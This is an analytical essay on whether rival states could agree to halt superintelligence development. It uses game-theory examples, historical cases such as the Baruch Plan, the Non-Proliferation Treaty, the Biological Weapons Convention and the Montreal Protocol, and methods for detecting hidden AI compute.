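In this example with illustrative numbers, two equally matched rivals each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 0. The winner of a race gets 50 and the loser gets −50, but if there is a catastrophe, each gets −100. Any race, by one state or both, causes a catastrophe with probability p. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

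| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −50(1 − p) − 100p |
| State races | 50(1 − p) − 100p | −100p |

If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 50(1 − p) is more than 100p, that is, when p is below one third. The state is then in a prisoner's dilemma. If p is above one third, the state is in an assurance game and does best to hold back if its rival does.

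If the rival races, a state does better to race too, as long as the probability of catastrophe, p, is below 100 per cent. Joining the race does not change the danger of catastrophe, only the state's chance of winning. For the same reason, the severity of the catastrophe does not affect the decision in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the rival may cause one anyway. If the rival is willing to stop, however, holding back removes the danger altogether, so the severity matters a great deal.

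A state whose p is above one third must therefore judge how likely its rival is to hold back. If the rival holds back, racing leaves the state 150p − 50 worse off than holding back would. If the rival races, holding back leaves the state 50(1 − p) worse off than racing would. Weighing each loss by its likelihood, the state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is at least (1 − p) / (2p).

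| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +35 | −10 | −55 | None is enough |
| 40% | −10 | −40 | −70 | 75% |
| 50% | −25 | −50 | −75 | 50% |
| 80% | −70 | −80 | −90 | 12.5% |

A government that puts the danger at 40 per cent will hold back only if it sees at least a 75 per cent chance that its rival will too. If it puts the danger at 80 per cent, it needs only a 12.5 per cent chance. But even then, it will race if it is sure its rival will.

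The one-third mark comes from assuming that catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses nearly the same model and shows that this ratio alone determines where the game changes. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the mark falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent. One reader objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, which would put the mark at 50 per cent.

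The worse it is to lose, the more a state needs to trust its rival, although the mark stays the same. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, a state that put the danger at 50 per cent would need 60 per cent confidence in its rival, instead of 50. Warnings about foreign domination therefore make a coalition harder to form, even among governments that would honour it.

The example also shows that the trust dilemma depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states want safety, not conquest. If states value winning only as a way to avoid losing, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint at any level of danger, and both states are always in an assurance game. But if leaders value supremacy for its own sake, a state that puts the danger at 10 per cent would race even against a rival it trusted completely. Supporters of racing usually describe it as self-defence, but much of what they promise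 from victory seems to go beyond safety.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

Suppose one state puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent and its rival puts it at 10. The worried state would hold back if it trusted its rival, but it knows the confident state stands to gain 35 by cheating, so it races too. Both states consider this race worse than a mutual halt, the worried one by 50 and the confident one by 10. One confident government can therefore break a coalition even if every other member is sincere.

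The confident state still has reason to accept inspections, because it would prefer a halt by both to a race by both. Suppose inspectors catch and stop a cheating state with probability d, and that state then loses 20. The average gain from cheating is 35(1 − d) − 20d, which falls below zero once d exceeds 35/55, or about 64 per cent. The worried state can then expect its rival to hold back without first persuading it that the danger is real.

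The heavier the penalty for cheating, the fewer cheats inspectors need to catch. If the penalty were 70, they would need to catch only a third. If there were no penalty and the other state resumed the race on equal terms, they would need to catch more than 78 per cent, and do so while the race was still equal. These figures don't show what share real inspectors could catch.

The two states' estimates also affect how much secrecy each would give up. The worried state would gain 50 by replacing a race with a reliable halt, so it could accept inspections as long as the secrets it lost were worth less than 50 to it. The confident state would gain only 10, so it has less reason to accept inspections, even though it is the one that most needs watching.

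### Leads, delays and hidden work

Real rivals are rarely equal. In the same example, a state that puts the danger at 10 per cent and its chance of winning at 70 per cent would expect 8 from a race and 0 from a halt, so it would prefer to race even if it were certain that its rival would stop too. At that level of danger, the same is true of any state that puts its chance of winning above about 61 per cent.

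Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a case in which only the trailing state refuses to pause. They assume that a racing state runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses for safety runs none. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states raced or both paused, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas imply that the leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state races because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

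The two results differ because they define holding back differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win later, so a pause amounts to a cautious slowdown. Under a complete halt, the leader gives up a likely victory. Negotiators who want a slowdown should therefore worry most about the trailing state, and those who want a halt should worry more about the leader.

Under the same formulas, a joint pause between equal rivals is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Catastrophe has to be almost nine times as bad before a state would pause while its rival races. Between those levels, a state would pause only if it trusted its rival to pause too. Both levels fall if winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser.

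A race also takes time, so states can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible if the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. Joint restraint cannot last when the risk is low, but either racing or restraint can last when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, restraint can last, and racing in all circumstances no longer makes sense for either company.

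Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide their progress. At intermediate risk, it lasts only if each company learns soon enough what the other has built. Otherwise, one company can secretly gain a lead and keep it after its rival starts racing too. At low risk, even immediate detection doesn't help, because both companies earn more by racing than by waiting. Inspectors can therefore prevent cheating on an agreement only if both companies want one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside each company to report on models before release.

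They also find that a leader too far ahead of safety research may race forever, because waiting for the research to catch up would cost too much. This is a good reason to agree early. Faster safety research makes restraint easier in their model, partly because companies that keep pace with it can still grow. They think the results may apply to the United States and China. But a company that falls behind in the model earns less money, whereas a state might fear losing its independence.

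### More members, more ways to fail

Trust becomes harder as more countries become able to build superintelligence, since any one of them can start a race. If a state has seven capable rivals and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all seven will is only 48 per cent. That would be too low for a state that needed 50 per cent confidence. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to achieve with more players. This supports starting with the United States and China, provided they can keep others from joining the race.

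Countries with no project of their own pose a different problem because they are tempted to let others bear the costs of sanctions. Economists call this free riding. Suppose sanctions by each of twenty countries would reduce the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, or 10 points in total. If each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, one country's sanctions are worth 0.5 to itself and 10 to the group. If sanctions cost each country 2, none has reason to impose them alone, although each would be better off by 8 if all twenty did.

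Countries deciding whether to impose sanctions face a prisoner's dilemma, even if the two leading powers are in an assurance game. More fear would help, but in this example catastrophe would have to become more than four times as bad before sanctions were worthwhile for a single country. A more practical remedy is to have sanctions start only when enough countries have joined, as in the middle-power plan. If the last few members decide whether the whole agreement takes effect, each of them has much more to gain by joining.

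### Sharing the winnings in advance

A leader that expects to win may need something in return for stopping. In the earlier case, if both states put the danger at 10 per cent, a race is worth +8 to the state with a 70 per cent chance of winning and −28 to its rival. The rival could give the leader something worth between 8 and 28, perhaps in trade or territorial concessions, and both would be better off than if they raced. Inspectors would still have to check that both had stopped.

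The states could also agree in advance to share whatever the winner gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025) suggest that the United States and China could each promise that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Superintelligence might also create so much wealth that a smaller, safe share would be worth more than a larger one won in a contest.

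Suppose such a sharing deal lowered the value of winning from +50 to +10 and raised the value of losing from −50 to −10. A state would then gain by racing alone only if it put the danger below about 9 per cent. The state that puts it at 10 per cent would no longer gain by cheating, and the leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning would now prefer a halt, even though neither had changed its view of the danger.

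Rivals have to agree to share before anyone knows who will win because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, the winner has no reason to share afterwards. But the winner also has no reason to keep an earlier promise unless something still forces it to. Security is also harder to share than wealth. A fifth of the world's income could make a country very rich, but a fifth of the world's military power might not protect it from whoever had the rest. If either government doubts the promise, it will act as if the deal had not changed what the winner gets.

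### What the model leaves out

The example treats each country as one person with one estimate of the danger. Abraham and colleagues similarly assume that governments guide their companies' choices. But a company may think its own safety methods are better than everyone else's and lobby against a halt that its government would accept. The reverse can also happen. In September 2026, American AI executives called for a slowdown and the US president refused. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits, so executives may want a slowdown for reasons other than safety.

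Leaders' interests can also differ from their country's. A reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* pointed out that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to live much longer, which would make winning far more valuable to them than to the country. Roussel and colleagues observe that the next presidential election pushes an American governing party towards decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours restraint, but governments facing an election are seldom patient.

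A long halt also has to survive changes of government. Suppose a country thinks its rival's present government has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the agreement and, if it does, the next government has the same chance. The chance that both will keep it is then 64 per cent. In the worked example, that is enough for a state to hold back if it puts the danger at 50 per cent, but not if it puts the danger at 40 per cent.

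## What earlier coalitions and arms treaties show

We need history to learn when rivals have actually held back, because models can only show when they should. It is easy, though, to pick only the examples that support an argument, and writers on AI have many to choose from. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they have drawn on civil aviation rules, the physics laboratory CERN, and treaties on missiles and poison gas, among others. Selective picking is harder when every case is examined with the same questions: whether governments could see the threat, whether it came from outside, whether it had already hurt anyone, whether members gave up something they wanted for themselves, and how long the arrangement lasted.

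### Coalitions against an invader

Britain, France and the Soviet Union could have combined against Germany in 1939. Their officers discussed an alliance in Moscow that August, but the talks failed, and Stalin made a pact with Hitler instead, in return for a share of eastern Europe. For nearly two years the Soviet Union sold Germany grain and oil. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Churchill offered help the same evening, and Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on 12 July. The United States entered the war in December, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In January 1942, 26 governments signed a joint declaration against the Axis.

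Hitler's ambitions were already well known in 1939, when Stalin made a pact with him. The main difference in 1941 was that Stalin could no longer make a deal. This suggests that states may not unite against superintelligence while the leading developer can still offer them something better, such as guaranteed access to its AI.

MIRI points out that the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual output at its peak, which shows how much states will pay to defeat a serious threat. But none of the Allies had to give up a weapon it wanted. The United States and Britain spent much of the war developing the atomic bomb without telling their ally Stalin, who learned of it from his spies.

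The alliance against Germany broke down soon after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Within days, the United States cut supplies to the Soviet Union, and Churchill had his planners study an attack on Soviet forces. Four years later, the Western Allies founded NATO to defend themselves against the Soviet Union.

China's Second United Front took longer to form and broke down sooner. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, but Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government kept fighting the Communists for five more years because Chiang wanted to defeat them before he faced Japan. In December 1936, one of his commanders kidnapped him and pressed him to end the civil war. The two parties announced their alliance in September 1937, two months after Japan began a full-scale invasion.

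In January 1941 Nationalist troops attacked part of the Communists' New Fourth Army and killed thousands. After the United States entered the war, both parties could expect Japan to lose, and both had reason to save their strength to fight each other. They were fighting a full civil war again by the summer of 1946, which the Communists won in 1949.

Another of MIRI's examples comes closer to a coalition formed in time. Athens, Sparta and their allies joined forces in 481 BC, while the Persian king Xerxes was still gathering his army in Asia Minor. But the Persians had landed at Marathon nine years earlier, and several Greek cities, including Thebes, eventually sided with Persia. MIRI also lists the Holy League of 1571, in which Venice and Spain fought the Ottoman Empire. Venice left after two years, made a separate peace and gave up Cyprus.

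### Balance of threat

Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, argued in *The origins of alliances* that states ally against whichever state seems most threatening, rather than whichever is strongest, as older theories held. He based this on a detailed study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. In his theory, a state seems more threatening if it is powerful, close by, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile. Shared ideology and foreign aid matter less in choosing allies, which helps explain how Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, could side with Stalin overnight. Stuenkel (2013) stresses in his *Book review* that the theory accounts for perceptions, so two governments facing the same danger may choose different allies.

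Walt wrote about states, and his theory fits a technology awkwardly. A superintelligence would be powerful and able to attack, and distance would offer little protection from it. But nobody has built one yet, so governments can judge only the intentions of the country building it. They will therefore tend to see the United States or China as the danger, and the theory predicts that they will ally against whichever frightens them more.

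A threatened state can also arm itself instead of seeking allies. If the threat is an army, it can do both, and its allies will usually welcome the extra weapons. But when the threat is a technology that coalition members want, arming means building it. By this reasoning, a strong state will respond to a rival's superintelligence project by starting its own. According to Wikipedia's *Balance of threat*, very weak states may side with the threatening power to protect themselves. The Vassal's Wager is a version of that choice.

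Walt's theory would predict a joint halt only if the United States and China each came to see the AI as a greater threat than the other country. MIRI argues that they should see it that way, but the theory's predictions depend on what states actually perceive.

A coalition of middle powers might form more easily, because anger at Washington could bring in members. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), Walt argued that the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats should surprise nobody. But these members would mainly want protection from Washington, and some might decide that AI of their own would protect them better than a ban.

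### The failure to control the atomic bomb

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, predicted an atomic arms race. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, and thought that only international agreements could provide security after that. Their estimate was nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans.

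Their thinking shaped a US government report of March 1946, mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It proposed an international authority that would control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. The report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman sent to negotiate at the United Nations, added enforcement to the proposal. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, he demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

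Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal five days later. The two sides disagreed mainly about the order of steps, because each wanted the other to take the early risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first.

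The UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council and used it on 22 June 1948, when the vote was nine to two. State Department records show that the American delegate thought the Soviet Union objected to losing sovereignty and had no doubt that the plan would work.

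A better offer might not have changed the result. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, notes that in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build the bomb. In October 1946 one of his scientific advisers warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection. A few weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, while the bomb programme continued. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had known that Truman would not give up his.

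When the Baruch Plan was proposed in 1946, the danger of the atomic bomb was not speculative, since the bomb had destroyed two cities the year before. That evidence made the weapon more attractive to a government that didn't have one. A demonstration of what advanced AI can do could have the same effect, unless it showed that the owner could not control the AI. Superintelligence might turn on the country that built it, which was not a risk with the atomic bomb. This is the best reason to expect that a plan for superintelligence could do better than Baruch's, but it helps only if both governments believe the risk is real.

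### Restraining everyone else

American and Soviet leaders cooperated far more successfully when the aim was to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states could have them within ten years. Kennedy warned publicly that as many as 25 states could have them by the 1970s. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) describes how this fear, and a particular worry about West Germany, brought the two sides together.

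The Soviet Union could not accept a US proposal for a NATO nuclear force that included West Germany. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls the understanding the two powers reached between 1964 and 1966 the critical step towards a treaty. NATO kept its existing arrangements, with American bombs in Europe under American control, and West Germany got no bomb of its own. Negotiators settled the wording in a New York hotel over one week in September 1966.

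The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognised five nuclear powers, two of which, France and China, did not join until 1992. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they got help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. That promise did little to constrain the superpowers, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s.

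The treaty has done well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to other states. More than 30 states have explored building a bomb, and nine have one today. Coe and Vaynman compare the arrangement to a cartel. The superpowers had to act together to coerce the states that resisted, and could do so only because most of the others complied willingly. Scholars disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. In a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany than Coe and Vaynman do.

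This precedent supports the later part of MIRI's plan, in which the United States and China keep everyone else from building superintelligence, but not the first part, in which they stop themselves from building it.

The cartel also depends on relations between its leaders. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, finds that Russia and China now obstruct pressure on Iran and North Korea that they once supported. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

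American officials had spotted another weakness before the signing. They warned that a country could legally come close to a bomb as a member, then withdraw and build one quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### A ban that one member secretly broke

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. He gave up fairly little, since the United States had nuclear weapons and some of his advisers doubted that germs were much use in war. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its main sponsors.

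Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Moscow did the opposite of Washington at about the same time and set up a large programme to exploit new discoveries in biotechnology. The ban therefore came just as the weapons it prohibited were becoming more promising. This problem will be worse for anyone negotiating limits on AI, because AI improves much faster than biology did in the 1970s.

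The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and almost 50 institutes and factories that worked under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries and a supposedly civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the full scale of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

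Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely suggested it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that the campaign may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the American programme never ended. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that it had stopped, and this kind of doubt can turn an assurance game into a race.

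The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but still no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. This is fairly normal for arms agreements outside the nuclear field. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major non-nuclear agreements have required verification since the Second World War. One covers chemical weapons, and the other, which its members have abandoned, limited conventional forces in Europe. Nuclear arms control would therefore offer the best models for a superintelligence treaty with serious inspections.

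### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an environmental treaty, but it resembles a halt on superintelligence in ways that the others don't. The danger came from the members' own companies, which made useful and profitable chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and most of the resulting skin cancers would have come decades later.

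Scientists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 a British team reported a large hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 they tightened this to a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

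Several things made this easier than stopping superintelligence would be. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, could develop and sell substitutes. The US government estimated that Americans would gain far more than they lost from the cuts, even if no other country made any. Cutting was therefore the United States' best choice whatever others did, so it wasn't in the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game described in the previous section. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

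The specialised AI that MIRI's draft would still allow is only a partial substitute for superintelligence. It might provide many of the benefits that voters want, but it would not give a government in a race the decisive strategic advantage it wants most.

Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost access to most of the market. The middle-power plan borrows this idea but sets a different condition for taking effect. The protocol could take effect only when its members accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, which kept the main users inside the trade barrier. The middle-power agreement's threshold is based on economic output and population, not AI, so the agreement could take effect with both of the leading AI countries outside it.

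### When smaller states go first

Ireland had no nuclear weapons and no plans to build any when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began his campaign against their spread at the United Nations in 1958. The Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* reports that the State Department called his proposal "potentially dangerous". NATO members feared that it would interfere with their plans to share American weapons. Aiken withdrew his draft resolution and asked only for a vote on a statement that more nuclear states would endanger peace. The statement passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions.

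Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, proposed a resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons every year. The UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960) records that his third attempt passed by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions. In December 1961, with Kennedy in office, the assembly unanimously adopted a stronger version.

The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, by the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll, shows how much Aiken left out to reach agreement. He set disarmament aside as unattainable for the time being, and his diplomats worded the 1961 text to avoid the question of NATO's weapons. He believed that only the superpowers could build a global agreement and that doing so was in their interest. Ireland then left the detailed negotiations to them, and these took almost seven more years.

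Finland and Norway are in a similar position with their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The Irish example suggests they could get the major powers to adopt an idea that suits both powers, such as common testing or reports of serious incidents. But Aiken never persuaded the superpowers to give up anything they badly wanted.

In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined it. The members' first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. In their declaration, members called nuclear weapons a fundamental threat to "the security of every state" and rejected nuclear deterrence, Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also expressed alarm that the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals.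 Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

Supporters hope that the ban will slowly make nuclear weapons shameful, which could take generations. The middle-power coalition plans to use sanctions instead, so the ban is little evidence of whether its approach would work, but more can be learned from which countries refused to join. Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea all stayed out, largely because they depend on American protection, even though the treaty has no trade penalties and requires no economic sacrifice. The coalition would need most of these countries, and would ask them to punish the United States.

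### Where superintelligence fits

| Case | Visible threat? | From outside? | Harm begun? | Did members give up something they wanted? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Allies and Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Money and lives, but no weapon | 1941–1945 |
| Second United Front | Yes | Yes | Yes | Their civil war, for a time | 1937–1946, badly strained from 1941 |
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | Yes | Neither side would | Never began |
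| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Mostly, for the superpowers | Not from new nuclear states | Superpowers little, others the bomb | Since 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Partly | No | Little | United States little, Soviet Union nothing | Since 1975, secretly broken until the early 1990s |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, from 1985 | No | Barely | Yes, but they had substitutes | Since 1989 |
| Halt on superintelligence | Disputed | No | Minor incidents | Yes, with only partial substitutes | Perhaps decades |

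The wartime coalitions are the worst match for a coalition to halt superintelligence, because they needed an invader and a halt might have to last for decades without a visible enemy. The treaties show that rivals can cooperate for much longer and without an attack, as long as the strongest members give up little or are compensated for what they give up.

Superintelligence most resembles the atomic bomb in 1946. It could decide the contest between the two strongest states, the leader's advantage may not last long, and each side would want the other to open its laboratories first. A ban on it would also share the main weakness of the biological weapons ban, because much of the forbidden research looks like ordinary science and becomes more rewarding every year.

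But it also shares some features with the successes. The United States and China would both gain by keeping superintelligence from terrorists and smaller rivals, as the superpowers did with the bomb. Few companies make the essential chips, just as few made CFCs. And if MIRI is right about loss of control, a country that built superintelligence would harm itself along with everyone else, as a country that used CFCs did. A government that fully accepted this would want to stop even if its rival did not. Governments accepted the ozone science within about two years of the hole's discovery, but there is no comparable evidence about AI so far.

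In these cases, two leading rivals never both gave up a weapon that had not yet done any harm and that each thought could be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 came closest. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defences very small, although a working shield might have let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. The treaty held for 30 years, but neither country knew how to build such a shield when they signed it, and the United States withdrew in 2002 to develop better defences.

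## Could members detect a forbidden project?

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for nearly two decades, partly because a factory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. Most software would be even easier to hide, since a programmer needs little more than a laptop. Advanced AI has so far been harder to hide than other software because developers train it on thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city.

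The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The site had enough power for about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI estimates that it had about as much computing power as 700,000 H100 chips. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors who dealt with only those five companies would therefore reach most of the world's supply.

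Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The largest projects are getting easier to see, but inspectors would have more chips to account for every month.

### Six ways to watch

Inspectors would have to check that known data centres do only the work their owners declare, and find any data centres that nobody has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats these as separate tasks.

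| Method | What it can reveal | How intrusive | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where new chips go | Moderate: makers and buyers report every transfer | Mostly |
| Inspection of data centres | What declared chips are doing | High: inspectors work near models, data and code | Yes, with constant access |
| Satellite images and power records | Undeclared sites | Low for images, higher for customers' power records | Yes for large sites |
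| Mechanisms on the chip | What a chip runs, and perhaps where it is | Low for staff, but owners must trust the design | No |
| National intelligence | Secret projects of any size | High, and hostile by nature | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that insiders know | Low for companies, dangerous for the person | Yes |

To keep a chip register, inspectors would record each new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would work today because few companies make the processors, only three make the fast memory they need, and none can yet match TSMC's capacity for packaging the two together. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. The register would miss chips stolen in transit and every chip sold before it began. After two years at the present rate of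 growth, those older chips would make up only about 16 per cent of all AI computing power ever sold. But a halt to superintelligence development would presumably slow chip production, and the older chips would then matter for much longer.

Once chips are in a known building, inspectors can watch them directly. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. This has a precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

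The main drawback of inspecting data centres is the loss of secrecy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less intrusive method, in which inspectors record a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The owner would later have to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. The method cannot detect work at a data centre that inspectors do not know about.

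Satellite images can reveal large data centres without anyone's permission. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded that one building at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia was running, partly because the moving fans on its cooling towers had left coloured traces in an image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the whole site at 170 MW and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on images, company statements and other evidence. A small research group could therefore estimate the size of a major Chinese AI project from abroad. Its power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is accurate enough to identify a huge data centre, but they don't show what it is training.

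Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one, but the sample contained only four of those.

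Electricity records can help members find hidden computing sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that sixteen H100s with their cooling would use about as much power as twenty American homes, day and night. Most businesses use far less at night, so a site with its own meter would stand out. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro used similar analysis against illegal cannabis growers. Parshall estimates that they had some 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing about as much power as sixteen H100s, and the company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. But the growers were stealing power, so BC Hydro could look for places where it supplied more electricity than its customers' meters recorded. An AI developer who paid for all its electricity would not create that discrepancy.

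Mechanisms built into chips could eventually do much of the inspectors' work. A chip might keep a secure record of what it ran, or prove roughly where it was by how quickly it answered a signal. Baker and colleagues think such features could leave the smallest margin of error, but the engineering problems are unsolved and existing chips might need replacing. It would be just as difficult for China and the United States to trust that each other's chips contained no hidden means of spying or sabotage. Monitoring devices attached to the outside of chips may be easier for both countries to examine, though those also need development.

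National intelligence agencies already look for secret weapons programmes. Arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 accepted this monitoring and forbade members to interfere with each other's satellites and similar equipment. To find a forbidden AI project, agencies could watch for unusual hiring, chip rentals and messages between researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that AI research is harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only notable physical traces. Even if spies find evidence, their government may refuse to show it to the countries whose support it needs.

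People who work on a secret project can expose it whatever its size. Scher, who works at MIRI, suggests rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its scheme gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A coalition could also offer asylum to an informant's family. These schemes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal or frightened they are. The defectors who exposed the Soviet programme came forward only after it had run for more than fifteen years.

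### Chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to show how many chips a new coalition would have to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

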